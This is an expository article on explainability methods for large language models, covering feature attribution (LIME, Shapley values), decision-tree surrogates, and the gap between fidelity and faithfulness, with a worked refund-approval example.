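# Explaining large language models with decision trees, extracted rules and tests of their reasoning chains

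## What there is to explain in a language model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes text, such as a question, an email or a half-finished program, and produces the words that come next. Chat assistants, coding agents and automated decision systems all run on this operation. Research on the explainability of large language models tries to establish why a model gave a particular output. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), an older branch of machine learning that deals with tasks such as scoring loan applications or classifying images. Its methods include scores for the parts of a prompt, decision trees and if-then rules that imitate a model's answers, and experiments that alter the reasoning a model writes out before answering. An explanation of any of these kinds can match a model's outputs without describing the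 computation that produced them, and much of the research is about determining whether it does describe that computation.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any stretch of text, the network computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product,

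P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

in which every factor depends on the prompt and on all the tokens already written.

The software usually picks the token by chance. If "approve" has a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" a probability of 0.1, it draws "approve" about nine times in ten. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can give different answers. A different token early on changes the probabilities of all later tokens, so two runs that start alike may end very differently. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the top one. When sampling is on, an explanation has to account for the probability of an answer, because any single answer is one random draw. Estimating that probability from answers alone takes many runs. If the true probability of approval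 is 0.3, a hundred runs will typically give between 21 and 39 approvals.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs all three sides, computes 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the sides to reach 30 cm. Each sentence or paragraph in a chain of thought counts as a step. Users can elicit a chain of thought by asking for one, but developers now also train models to produce one. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make its reasoning models write a long chain of thought before responding. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the model writes this text into a scratchpad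 as part of the same response, ahead of the final answer.

Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the model computes its answer partly from its chain of thought. The answer still may not depend on what the steps state. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that is given a problem about starting with 10 apples, eating 3 and collecting 5, and correctly answers 12. The written arithmetic is right, but the model could have produced the same text by subtracting and adding or by matching the problem to a familiar pattern from its training data.

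### A refund example

Suppose a shop uses a language model to approve or refuse refund requests. A request may contain a receipt (R), a recent purchase date (D) and polite wording (P). The model approves with the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Request contains | Approval without polite wording | Approval with polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neither receipt nor recent date | 0.1 | 0.1 |
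| Receipt only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Recent date only | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Receipt and recent date | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Politeness never affects the probability. The receipt and the date do, and each has a larger effect when the other is present. A receipt adds 0.2 to the probability when the date is missing and 0.6 when it is there. The receipt's contribution therefore has no single obvious value. Shapley values, which divide credit among features, are one way to calculate a single number for it.

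People may want different things from an explanation of this model. A customer wants to know why the model refused one particular request. An auditor cares more about the model's general policy, meaning which kinds of request it approves across thousands of cases. If the model writes a chain of thought first ("The customer has attached a receipt. The purchase was nine days ago."), a developer may want to know whether either sentence affects the decision. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. The sentence about the purchase date could have no effect on the decision even though the date itself matters a great deal, because the model can read the date directly from the request.

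An explanation of one answer is local, and an explanation of behaviour over many inputs is global. Atakishiyev and colleagues write the local case as an optimisation problem. Let f be the language model, x the prompt and N a neighbourhood of similar prompts. The method looks for a simple function g that minimises

L(f, g; N) + λ·Ω(g),

where L measures how far g departs from f within the neighbourhood, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the price of complexity. Their formulation takes the model's most probable token as its output, which leaves sampling aside. Some authors, they among them, also use "global" for accounts of a model's internal mechanism. The narrower sense, behaviour over many inputs, is the more useful one here.

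A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) defines the global version of the task as taking a black-box model and a dataset and returning a comprehensible predictor, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, that mimics the model everywhere. Imitating a model over a small region is easier. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) illustrates this with a curved decision boundary, which a straight line can match closely over a short stretch but not as a whole. Similarly, the rule "approve if there is a receipt" always gives the refund model's likelier answer when every request has a recent date, but it no longer always does so when requests without a date are included.

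Methods also differ in how much of the model they need. A black-box explanation, which many authors call model-agnostic, uses only inputs and outputs, so it applies to any model without opening it. A white-box explanation uses the model's weights or its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add grey-box access for partial views such as the log-probabilities of output tokens. Such a view can save a lot of work. If the refund model answers with one word and no chain of thought, the 0.9 is there to read after a single run, while a black-box investigator has to estimate it by sampling. (A "white-box model" is something else again. In Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, it is a model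 simple enough to understand as it stands, such as a linear model or a decision tree.)

### Why text is harder than a table

XAI researchers developed many of these methods for tables. A bank's table of loan applicants has the same columns in every row, and each column means something by itself. The model returns a single number, the applicant's score. An investigator can raise an applicant's income slightly, or replace it with the average, and see how the score changes.

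Text is not divided into fixed columns as a table is. Prompts vary in length, and a single token may carry little meaning alone, a problem Mumuni and Mumuni also raise about single pixels in an image. Words also cannot be changed by a small amount. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that this hampers a standard check on explanations, which is to shift the input slightly and see whether the explanation stays the same. Deleting "receipt" from "I have attached the receipt" leaves a broken sentence, and the model may react to the broken grammar as much as to the missing fact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, list such unusual inputs among the problems that affect evaluations of explanations, and Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about deleting steps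 from a chain of thought.

The output is also text, so someone has to decide whether "We can offer you store credit" counts as an approval. The number of possible tests is also much larger. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, while keeping or deleting each word of a 200-word prompt gives 2²⁰⁰.

Researchers avoid much of this by grouping the text into a few units that are meaningful to a reader. R, D and P were chosen this way, and that choice limits what an explanation can show. If the refund model also responded to the customer's surname, no score or rule written in terms of R, D and P would identify the surname as a factor.

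### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Shanklin and colleagues observe that writers often swap the two words, but the refund example shows why they need to be kept separate.

Take 100 requests and, for each, the model's more likely answer. Compare that answer with the rule "approve if there is a receipt".

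| Request contains | Number of requests | Model's likelier answer | Receipt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and recent date | 48 | approve | approve |
| Neither | 48 | refuse | refuse |
| Receipt only | 2 | refuse | approve |
| Recent date only | 2 | refuse | refuse |

The rule agrees with the model on 98 requests out of 100, but it leaves out the date, which affects the model's answer just as much as the receipt does. The rule "approve if the date is recent" also scores 98. If the customers behind the 48 complete requests all happened to write politely and the other 52 did not, "approve if the wording is polite" would score 100, even though politeness has no effect on this model.

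The high scores come from the mix of requests, in which receipts and recent dates nearly always appear together. With 25 requests of each kind, the receipt rule would agree on only 75. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the input, shows the rule's error more directly. Removing the date from a complete request lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.3, but the receipt rule still gives "approve". Sampling makes the receipt rule harder to distinguish from the better rule, "approve if there is a receipt and a recent date". Against single sampled answers to the original 100 requests, the receipt rule would agree 88.4 times on average and the better rule 89.2 times.

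Critics of surrogates made this point before large language models were common. *How do I fool you?* (2019) argues that when features are correlated, an explanation can reach high fidelity using entirely different features from those the model uses. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) notes that an explanation can lead to the right decision while omitting relevant features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) finds a real case in the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model. According to the paper, COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and the evidence for ProPublica's claim about race disappears once an analysis allows for that. Race could therefore be important in the surrogate without being important in COMPAS.

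Even a rule with perfect fidelity may not show how a model reached its answers. The rule "Approve if there is a receipt and a recent date" matches the refund model's more likely answer on all 100 requests, but a model could produce those answers by checking the receipt first, by counting favourable facts, or by recalling similar cases. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the premise that would justify inferring a model's reasoning from its answers, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They present it as an assumption behind existing tests and leave its validity to later discussion. It is hard to believe as a general claim, since different procedures can compute the same function.

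Researchers disagree about how much detail a faithful explanation needs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so anything simpler must be wrong somewhere and should not be called an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation loses information but conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues ask only for a correct account of the causally important parts, and they break this requirement down into four criteria. The graded view seems more workable, since the two-condition refund rule ignores the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 but is still a much better description than the receipt rule. Degrees of faithfulness are hard to measure, though. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three established faithfulness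 measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. The problem is acute for language models because next-token prediction trains them to write plausible text. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a model's account of its own answer, a self-explanation, as generally a narrative after the fact, not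 a verifiable log of the computation.

### Access to the chain of thought

To test whether a reasoning step matters, an investigator needs the actual text of the steps and usually a way to edit it and have the model continue from there. Neither is publicly available for several proprietary models. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, the reasoning that users of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 can see is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text. The full reasoning is sent between developer and server only in encrypted form. If a developer adds text to an empty reasoning block and sends it back, the server ignores the added text. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini 3 series.

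A summary can omit the step that mattered, so a test based on summaries cannot distinguish a fault in the chain of thought from one in the summary. Outside evaluators sometimes get more than summaries. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict these evaluators to black-box access, which in some cases includes chains of thought. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, received the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

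Open-weight models, whose developers release the weights for anyone to download, are far easier to study. Researchers can stop one in the middle of a chain, rewrite a sentence, sample new continuations and read the activations. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such family, which exposes its reasoning in full. For a comparison in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI needed outside models with complete chains of thought and used Kimi K2 Thinking, a small DeepSeek R1 model and one older proprietary system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the evidence about reasoning steps comes from open-weight models, many of them small, and outsiders can rarely check how well it applies to the largest proprietary ones.

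## Scoring the parts of a prompt by removing them

An investigator who cannot read a model's weights or its chain of thought can still change the prompt and query the model again, as in the earlier test that removed the date from a complete refund request. Feature attribution methods extend this test to every part of an input and score how much each part contributes to the output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, are older than today's language models, and most methods for scoring prompts adapt one of them.

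### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one answer at a time in four steps.

1. Perturb the input. LIME describes the input x as a list of ones and zeros, one for each part, where 1 means that the part is present. The complete, polite refund request is (1, 1, 1). LIME creates variants by switching randomly chosen parts to 0.
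2. Query the model on each variant z and record the output f(z), here the probability of approval.
3. Weight the variants by closeness to the original. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance between texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.
4. Fit a linear function g that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all variants, using only a limited number of parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

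The refund request has only three parts, so there are eight variants and LIME could query them all. If all eight count equally, the fitted coefficients are 0.4 for the receipt, 0.4 for the date and 0 for politeness. The fitted line predicts probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for requests with neither the receipt nor the date, one of them, or both. The true probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. If a variant's weight halves with each part removed, the receipt and date coefficients rise to 0.47. As the weighting narrows further, they approach 0.6, the effect of removing only the receipt or only the date from the complete request. The refund model is the same throughout, so the scores depend partly on the investigator's choice of σ.

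Even a rough fit can show that a model relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts not used in training, but for one post the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

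Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. A list of present and absent parts cannot express some behaviours, such as an image classifier's reaction to an overall sepia tone, and a linear model may fit badly even close to the input. The 2019 paper *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* adds a third limit, which is that the random choice of variants makes the scores uncertain.

### Shapley values

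The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on it. Let N be the set of n parts and v(S) the model's output when only the parts in S are present. The score of part i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

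The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the parts in which those in S, and no others, come before part i. The second is the gain from adding i to the parts in S. For the receipt in the refund example, the sum has four terms.

| Parts already present | Share of orders | Gain from adding the receipt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Polite wording | 1/6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.033 |
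| Recent date | 1/6 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.100 |
| Recent date and polite wording | 1/3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.200 |

The products add up to 0.4. The date also gets 0.4, since the model treats the two documents alike, and politeness gets 0 because it never changes the probability. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the complete request (0.9) and the empty one (0.1).

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus the starting value must add up to the model's output. Absent parts must score zero. And if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that part's score must not fall. They also show that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values with a particular set of sample weights in place of its usual ones.

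The equal split doesn't show how the two documents work together. A second refund model might approve with probability 0.1 with neither document, 0.5 with one and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.4, 0.4 and 0. In that model, a receipt always adds 0.4. In the original model, half of the total gain of 0.8 arises only when both documents are present, and approval is the more likely answer only with both. A customer with a receipt but no recent date has a 0.5 chance of approval in the second model and a 0.3 chance in the original, although the scores are the same for both.

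Some methods therefore score combinations of parts as well as single ones. *SPEX* (2025) does this for language models. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust method of its kind to handle about 1,000 parts.

### What changes when the input is a prompt

Methods differ first in which parts of a prompt they score. *TokenSHAP* (2024) scores tokens or short strings. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, mostly score sentences in the documents a model consults to answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, begin with large units such as sentences and then divide only a few of them into phrases or words. Other methods score whole documents, which often repeat one another. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this makes it unrealistic to treat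 them as independent. If two documents each contain the answer, removing either one changes nothing, so a method that removes one document at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values give each document half the credit.

A document can influence an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and produces a false statement, scoring by removal should give that sentence a high score, but a search for supporting text may find nothing. Shapley values can be used for either kind of attribution. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit among sources according to how well each supports the key points of an answer, so its scores measure support even though they are exact Shapley values.

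Methods also differ in how they remove parts of a text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens. *SPEX* replaces each missing word with a mask token. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position and averages over the tokens in the vocabulary that could fill it. The original SHAP definition also uses an average. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the parts in S, averaged over the values the missing parts usually take when those in S are present.

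That choice can reverse a result. Suppose that, of the 100 requests discussed earlier, in which receipts and recent dates nearly always came together, only the 48 complete ones were worded politely. If "missing" means "averaged over the requests that match the known parts", the Shapley values of a complete, polite request are about 0.13 for the receipt, 0.13 for the date and 0.14 for politeness. The model ignores politeness, but it gets the highest score because every polite request is complete. Lundberg and Lee suggest treating the parts as independent to make the averaging easier. Politeness then scores zero again, but the average includes combinations that hardly ever occur.

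Deleting words can leave broken sentences, as mentioned earlier. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps with fluent text and leave the remaining words unchanged. It uses 20 variants of each input, ten meant to preserve the classifier's answer and ten meant to push it towards a different one. On 150 short texts, the resulting scores agreed better than LIME's with the words that human annotators had marked. The classifiers were small BERT models, and agreement with annotators is a test of plausibility. Filling a gap also changes what the score measures. Replacing "terrible" with "great" measures the contrast between the two words, which may be much larger than the effect of leaving "terrible" out.

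LIME and SHAP also need the model's answer as a number. If token probabilities are available, the number can be the probability of the original answer under the altered prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put this probability on a log-odds scale and can compute it for a single sentence of the answer. If only the text is available, an investigator can measure how similar the new answer is to the old one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) similarly adapts LIME to score sentences by how much the generated answer deteriorates. Text similarity can miss a reversed decision, however, because "We can approve your refund" and "We cannot approve your refund" differ by only a few letters.

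Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several such conversions on small, older models. Rankings of the input parts based on two similarity measures correlated at 0.75 on a summarisation task and 0.83 on a question-answering task, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings based on the original answer's probability clearly differed from both. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more participants thought that a similarity measure explained the summaries better than the probability did. The researchers caution that these perceptions may not match how well the scores describe the model.

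Cost is the remaining difficulty. An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset of the parts, which means 2ⁿ subsets and over a million queries for 20 sentences. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial text, lists this as a notable limitation. Researchers cut the number in different ways:

- Cohen-Wang and colleagues query the model on random subsets and fit a linear function that uses few sentences. In one example with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, 32 altered contexts were enough for 98 sentences. This works when only a handful of sentences matter and their effects roughly add up.
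- Monteiro Paes and colleagues remove only neighbouring units together, or limit the number of variants to a fixed multiple of the number of units, such as ten.
- *AttriBoT* (2024) removes one source at a time and can run the test on a smaller model that stands in for the target. The smaller the stand-in, the less its scores agree with the target's.

Small samples make the scores unstable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used five random seeds to repeat sampled Shapley calculations for text classifiers. With 25 to 200 altered texts for each input, which are common settings, the rankings from different runs had a correlation of only 0.16. Running the method twice could easily produce two different lists of important words for the same answer.

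### Shapley values when the answers are random

The formula treats v(S) as a fixed number, but v(S) can vary when the model samples its answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which Shapley principles still hold when it varies. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference in value between the full and the empty prompt. Symmetry gives equal scores to parts that contribute equally, and the null-player principle gives zero to a part that contributes nothing.

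They compare four implementations. The first queries the model each time the formula needs a value. The second stores the model's answer for each subset of parts and reuses it. The third uses a sliding window, calculating Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring parts while keeping the other parts in place, and then averages the results. The fourth, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time from the full prompt. The last column of the table shows the results of applying each implementation to the refund model, where the probabilities are known exactly.

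| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Queries for n parts | Scores for receipt, date, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | no | yes | yes | about n × 2ⁿ | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 2ⁿ | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Sliding window of w parts | no | no | yes | about 2ʷ per window | 0.4, 0.5, 0 (w = 2) |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | n + 1 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 |

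Efficiency fails with fresh answers because the calculation uses the same subset several times. The value for "receipt only" is added to the receipt's score and subtracted from the date's. If the two queries return different answers, the terms do not cancel and the total is wrong. The sliding window fails because it can give equally important parts different scores. With a window of two, the date shares one window with the receipt and another with politeness. The receipt always stays in place in the second window, so the date scores 0.6 there and 0.5 on average, more than the equally important receipt.

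Scoring a prompt with ten parts takes about 10,000 queries if the model is queried again each time an answer is needed, or 1,024 if answers are stored and reused. Using a sliding window of three parts reduces this to about 64 queries, and leave-one-out takes 11.

The "yes" entries are weaker guarantees than they appear. Naudot and colleagues point out that symmetry applies only if two parts have equal measured effects in every comparison, and the null-player principle only if a part's measured effect is zero in every comparison. Random answers rarely meet these conditions. In the refund example, if the investigator samples one decision per query and counts approval as 1 and refusal as 0, politeness scores zero on average, but a single calculation is typically off by about 0.25. Storing the answers doesn't reduce this error. If the stored answer is "refuse" for a request with only a receipt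 and "approve" for a polite request with a receipt, that pair alone adds 1/6 to the score for politeness. The complete set of scores still satisfies all three principles, but only for the stored answers, which may represent the model poorly.

Averaging 100 answers for each subset reduces the typical error for politeness to about 0.025, but requires 800 queries for three parts. Naudot and colleagues note that repeated sampling makes the scores more stable but does not restore efficiency if the method keeps drawing fresh answers. They also warn that stored answers can make a model look less random than it is in use.

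Their experiment used one model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, at a low temperature. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was one part, and the number measured how similar the new answer was to the answer for the full list. Across prompts of different lengths, scores from stored answers agreed most consistently with scores from fresh ones, while leave-one-out fluctuated noticeably. The fresh-answer scores used as the reference contain sampling noise themselves, so the comparison measures how far the methods agree, not their accuracy. The paper suggests the same calculation could score the steps of a chain of thought, although each query to a reasoning model costs more.

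### LAMP: scoring the reasons a model states

Words and sentences are not always the units in which people want an explanation. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, fit a linear model over the reasons that the language model itself gives. For a film review, the method works as follows:

1. It asks the model ten times for the probability that the review is positive, along with five reasons and an importance weight for each.
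2. It has the model merge the resulting 50 reasons into five, and then asks for the weights of those five.
3. It changes the five weights randomly by small proportions and sends the review back with the same reasons and the new weights. The model reports a new probability. LAMP does this 50 times.
4. It fits a linear function from the weights to the reported probabilities. Each coefficient estimates how strongly the probability responds to the weight of one reason.

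The review itself stays the same throughout. LAMP also estimates how curved the relationship is and discards changes too large for a straight line.

R² measures how well the line fits, as the share of the variation in the reported probabilities that the line accounts for. The experiments tested four proprietary and open-weight models on film reviews, prompts that may only look harmful, and hateful comments.

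| Model | Film reviews | Possibly harmful prompts | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

For Mistral Large, the linear fit leaves 70 to 80% of the variation unexplained. Some of the R² would appear by chance, since a regression with five predictors and about 50 data points has an average R² of roughly 0.10 on pure noise. A single fit needs about 0.21 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Averages of 0.16 to 0.20 suggest some relationship, but many of the individual fits behind them are probably indistinguishable from noise.

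Chen and colleagues attribute the low values mostly to flat regions, where the model reports a probability near 0 or 1 and small changes to the weights hardly move it. This leaves little variation for the line to explain. Their data partly support this explanation. On film reviews, Mistral Large reached 0.48 where its probabilities were in the middle range and 0.27 near the extremes, but on hateful comments the values were almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.20. They also tested for departures from linearity and found none in 466 of 529 fits. This is weak evidence for a linear relationship, because such a test also tends to find nothing when the data are mostly noise.

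Another test checked whether the fitted line still made accurate predictions when the text changed. A language model rewrote each text to emphasize some reasons more and others less. The model under study then reported a probability and weights for the new version, and the line was used to predict the probability from those weights. For Mistral Large on film reviews, the mean squared error was 0.009, against 0.167 for always predicting 0.5. The rewritten texts stayed close to the originals, so this low error is weaker evidence than it may seem beside an R² of 0.30. The natural benchmark would be to predict no change in the probability, but the paper's only simple baselines are a constant 0.5, a random guess and the line's intercept.

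The clinical test used 13 published case files in gastroenterology. Three specialists, who did not know the diagnoses, judged how each finding bore on the possible diseases, and the authors compared these judgments with the direction of LAMP's coefficients. Agreement ranged from 0.461 for Mistral Large to 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini, while the specialists agreed with one another at 0.635. The authors conclude that the models' factors capture a signal at least as valid as the physicians' judgments. Thirteen cases is a small sample for that conclusion. Agreement with doctors also shows only that the scores make medical sense, because a faithful explanation of a model that diagnosed patients for bad reasons would disagree with the specialists.

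The design also limits what even a perfect fit could show. LAMP changes a stated weight in the prompt and measures whether the reported probability changes with it. Suppose the refund model listed politeness among its reasons, although polite wording has no effect on ordinary requests. Telling the model to give politeness more weight might well still raise the probability of approval. Chen and colleagues accept that the line identifies which reported factors the model responds to and should not be used to explain the mechanism.

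An R² of 0.2 supports only the even weaker claim that, over many texts, the reported probabilities respond somewhat to the stated weights. For a single text, the fit is too loose to predict the effect of a new weight or to rank reasons with similar coefficients. The low R² doesn't prove that the stated reasons are irrelevant, since a confident model can produce the same value. Asking the model several times with unchanged weights would help to separate these cases by showing how much the probability varies when the prompt stays the same.

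## Fitting decision trees and other simple models to the answers

A decision tree can show what the Shapley values for the refund model left out, which is that approval is likely only when both documents are present. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path through the questions ends in a predicted answer. One tree can cover many inputs, so it usually serves as a global explanation. The idea predates language models: *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites TREPAN, from 1995, as an early method for extracting trees from neural networks. (The search trees that some researchers read out of a chain of thought are something different.)

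### Growing a tree for the refund model

Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe the standard algorithm, called CART (classification and regression trees). An investigator can use it on a language model as follows:

1. Describe each input by features, such as receipt, recent date and polite wording.
2. Collect the model's answer to each input. The tree learns from these answers and never sees the correct ones.
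3. For each feature, divide the inputs into two groups and measure how mixed the answers in each group are. Keep the split that reduces the mixture most.
4. Repeat within each group until all its answers are the same or too few inputs remain.
5. Prune the tree by removing splits that add little.
6. Measure fidelity on new inputs.

The Gini index is a common measure of how mixed a set of answers is. For yes-or-no answers, it equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of approvals. It is 0 when all answers agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

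Suppose a data set has 80 refund requests, ten for each of the eight combinations of features. Each request is labelled with the model's more likely answer. The model approves the 20 complete requests and refuses the other 60, so the Gini index is 0.375 before the first split.

| First split | Gini with the feature | Gini without it | Weighted average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
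| Recent date | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Polite wording | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

Receipt and date tie, and the software has to pick one. Suppose it picks the receipt. The model refuses all 40 requests without a receipt, so that branch is finished. The date then separates the other 40 perfectly, which gives three paths:

- No receipt: refuse.
- Receipt but no recent date: refuse.
- Receipt and recent date: approve.

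Each path through the tree is a rule. The tree gives the model's more likely answer to every request and correctly leaves out politeness. The receipt comes first only because of how the software broke the tie. A tree that starts with the date would give the same answers, so the order of the questions is not evidence that the model checks the receipt first.

Agreement is lower if the investigator samples only one answer to each request. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines the fidelity at a leaf, the end of a path, as the estimated probability that the black-box model gives the same output as the tree. Fidelity is 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three paths above, and 0.8 overall. No tree could do better here, because the remaining disagreement comes from sampling. This randomness is also the reason for pruning. Among requests with only a receipt, the model might happen to approve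 four of the ten polite ones and two of the ten others. An unpruned tree could then add a question about politeness, even though the difference is due to chance.

CART picks one split at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. If the model approved requests with exactly one of the two documents, a first split on either document would not reduce the Gini index, and the algorithm might stop there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests giving the model's answers to solvers that search for the best whole tree of limited depth. TREPAN addresses the problem by allowing conditions of the form "at least m of these n". With "at least two of receipt and recent date", the refund tree needs only one question.

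### Depth, readability and stability

A tree can also predict the probability of approval. CART then measures how mixed a group is by the variance of its probabilities, and each leaf predicts its group's average. On the 80 requests, each added question improves the fit.

| Leaves | Questions | Variance left | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.090 | 0 |
| 2 | receipt | 0.050 | 0.44 |
| 3 | receipt, then date if there is a receipt | 0.005 | 0.94 |
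| 4 | receipt, then date in both branches | 0 | 1 |

Pruning keeps the tree with the lowest value of (remaining variance) + α × (number of leaves), where α is the penalty per leaf. Any α between 0.005 and 0.0425 selects the three-leaf tree. This tree has one fewer path to read, but it predicts 0.2 for every request without a receipt, although the true values are 0.1 and 0.3.

With more features, an accurate tree quickly becomes harder to read. A full tree of depth 3 has eight paths, while one of depth 7 has 128, each with seven conditions. State and colleagues call decision trees transparent unless they are large. Other surrogates also become harder to read as they become more accurate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 clinical prediction models, using only queries. Its formulas had a median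 of 128 terms, against 42 for an analyst's, and matched the clinical model more closely than the analyst's in 28 of the 32 cases. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fitted surrogates to an essay scorer built on DeBERTa, a small language model. A random forest, which averages many trees, fitted best in every condition, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.95, while the simpler summaries mostly fitted only moderately well. A random forest is too complicated to read, so the study explained it with SHAP scores, which describe the essay scorer only as far as the forest matches it.

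Even a short tree may depend on which requests happen to be in the sample. In the earlier set of 100 requests, receipts and recent dates nearly always came together. If each leaf must hold at least 10% of the requests, the limit that Mairhöfer and colleagues set for most of their trees, receipt and date tie again, but the tree must stop after one question because a second would create a leaf with only two requests. Adding one refused request with only a receipt breaks the tie and produces the tree "approve if the date is recent", while adding one with only a recent date produces "approve if there is a receipt". One added request therefore determines whether the explanation mentions the receipt or the date, although fidelity is about the same either way. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which replaces LIME's linear function with a kind of decision tree, measures stability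 separately from fidelity.

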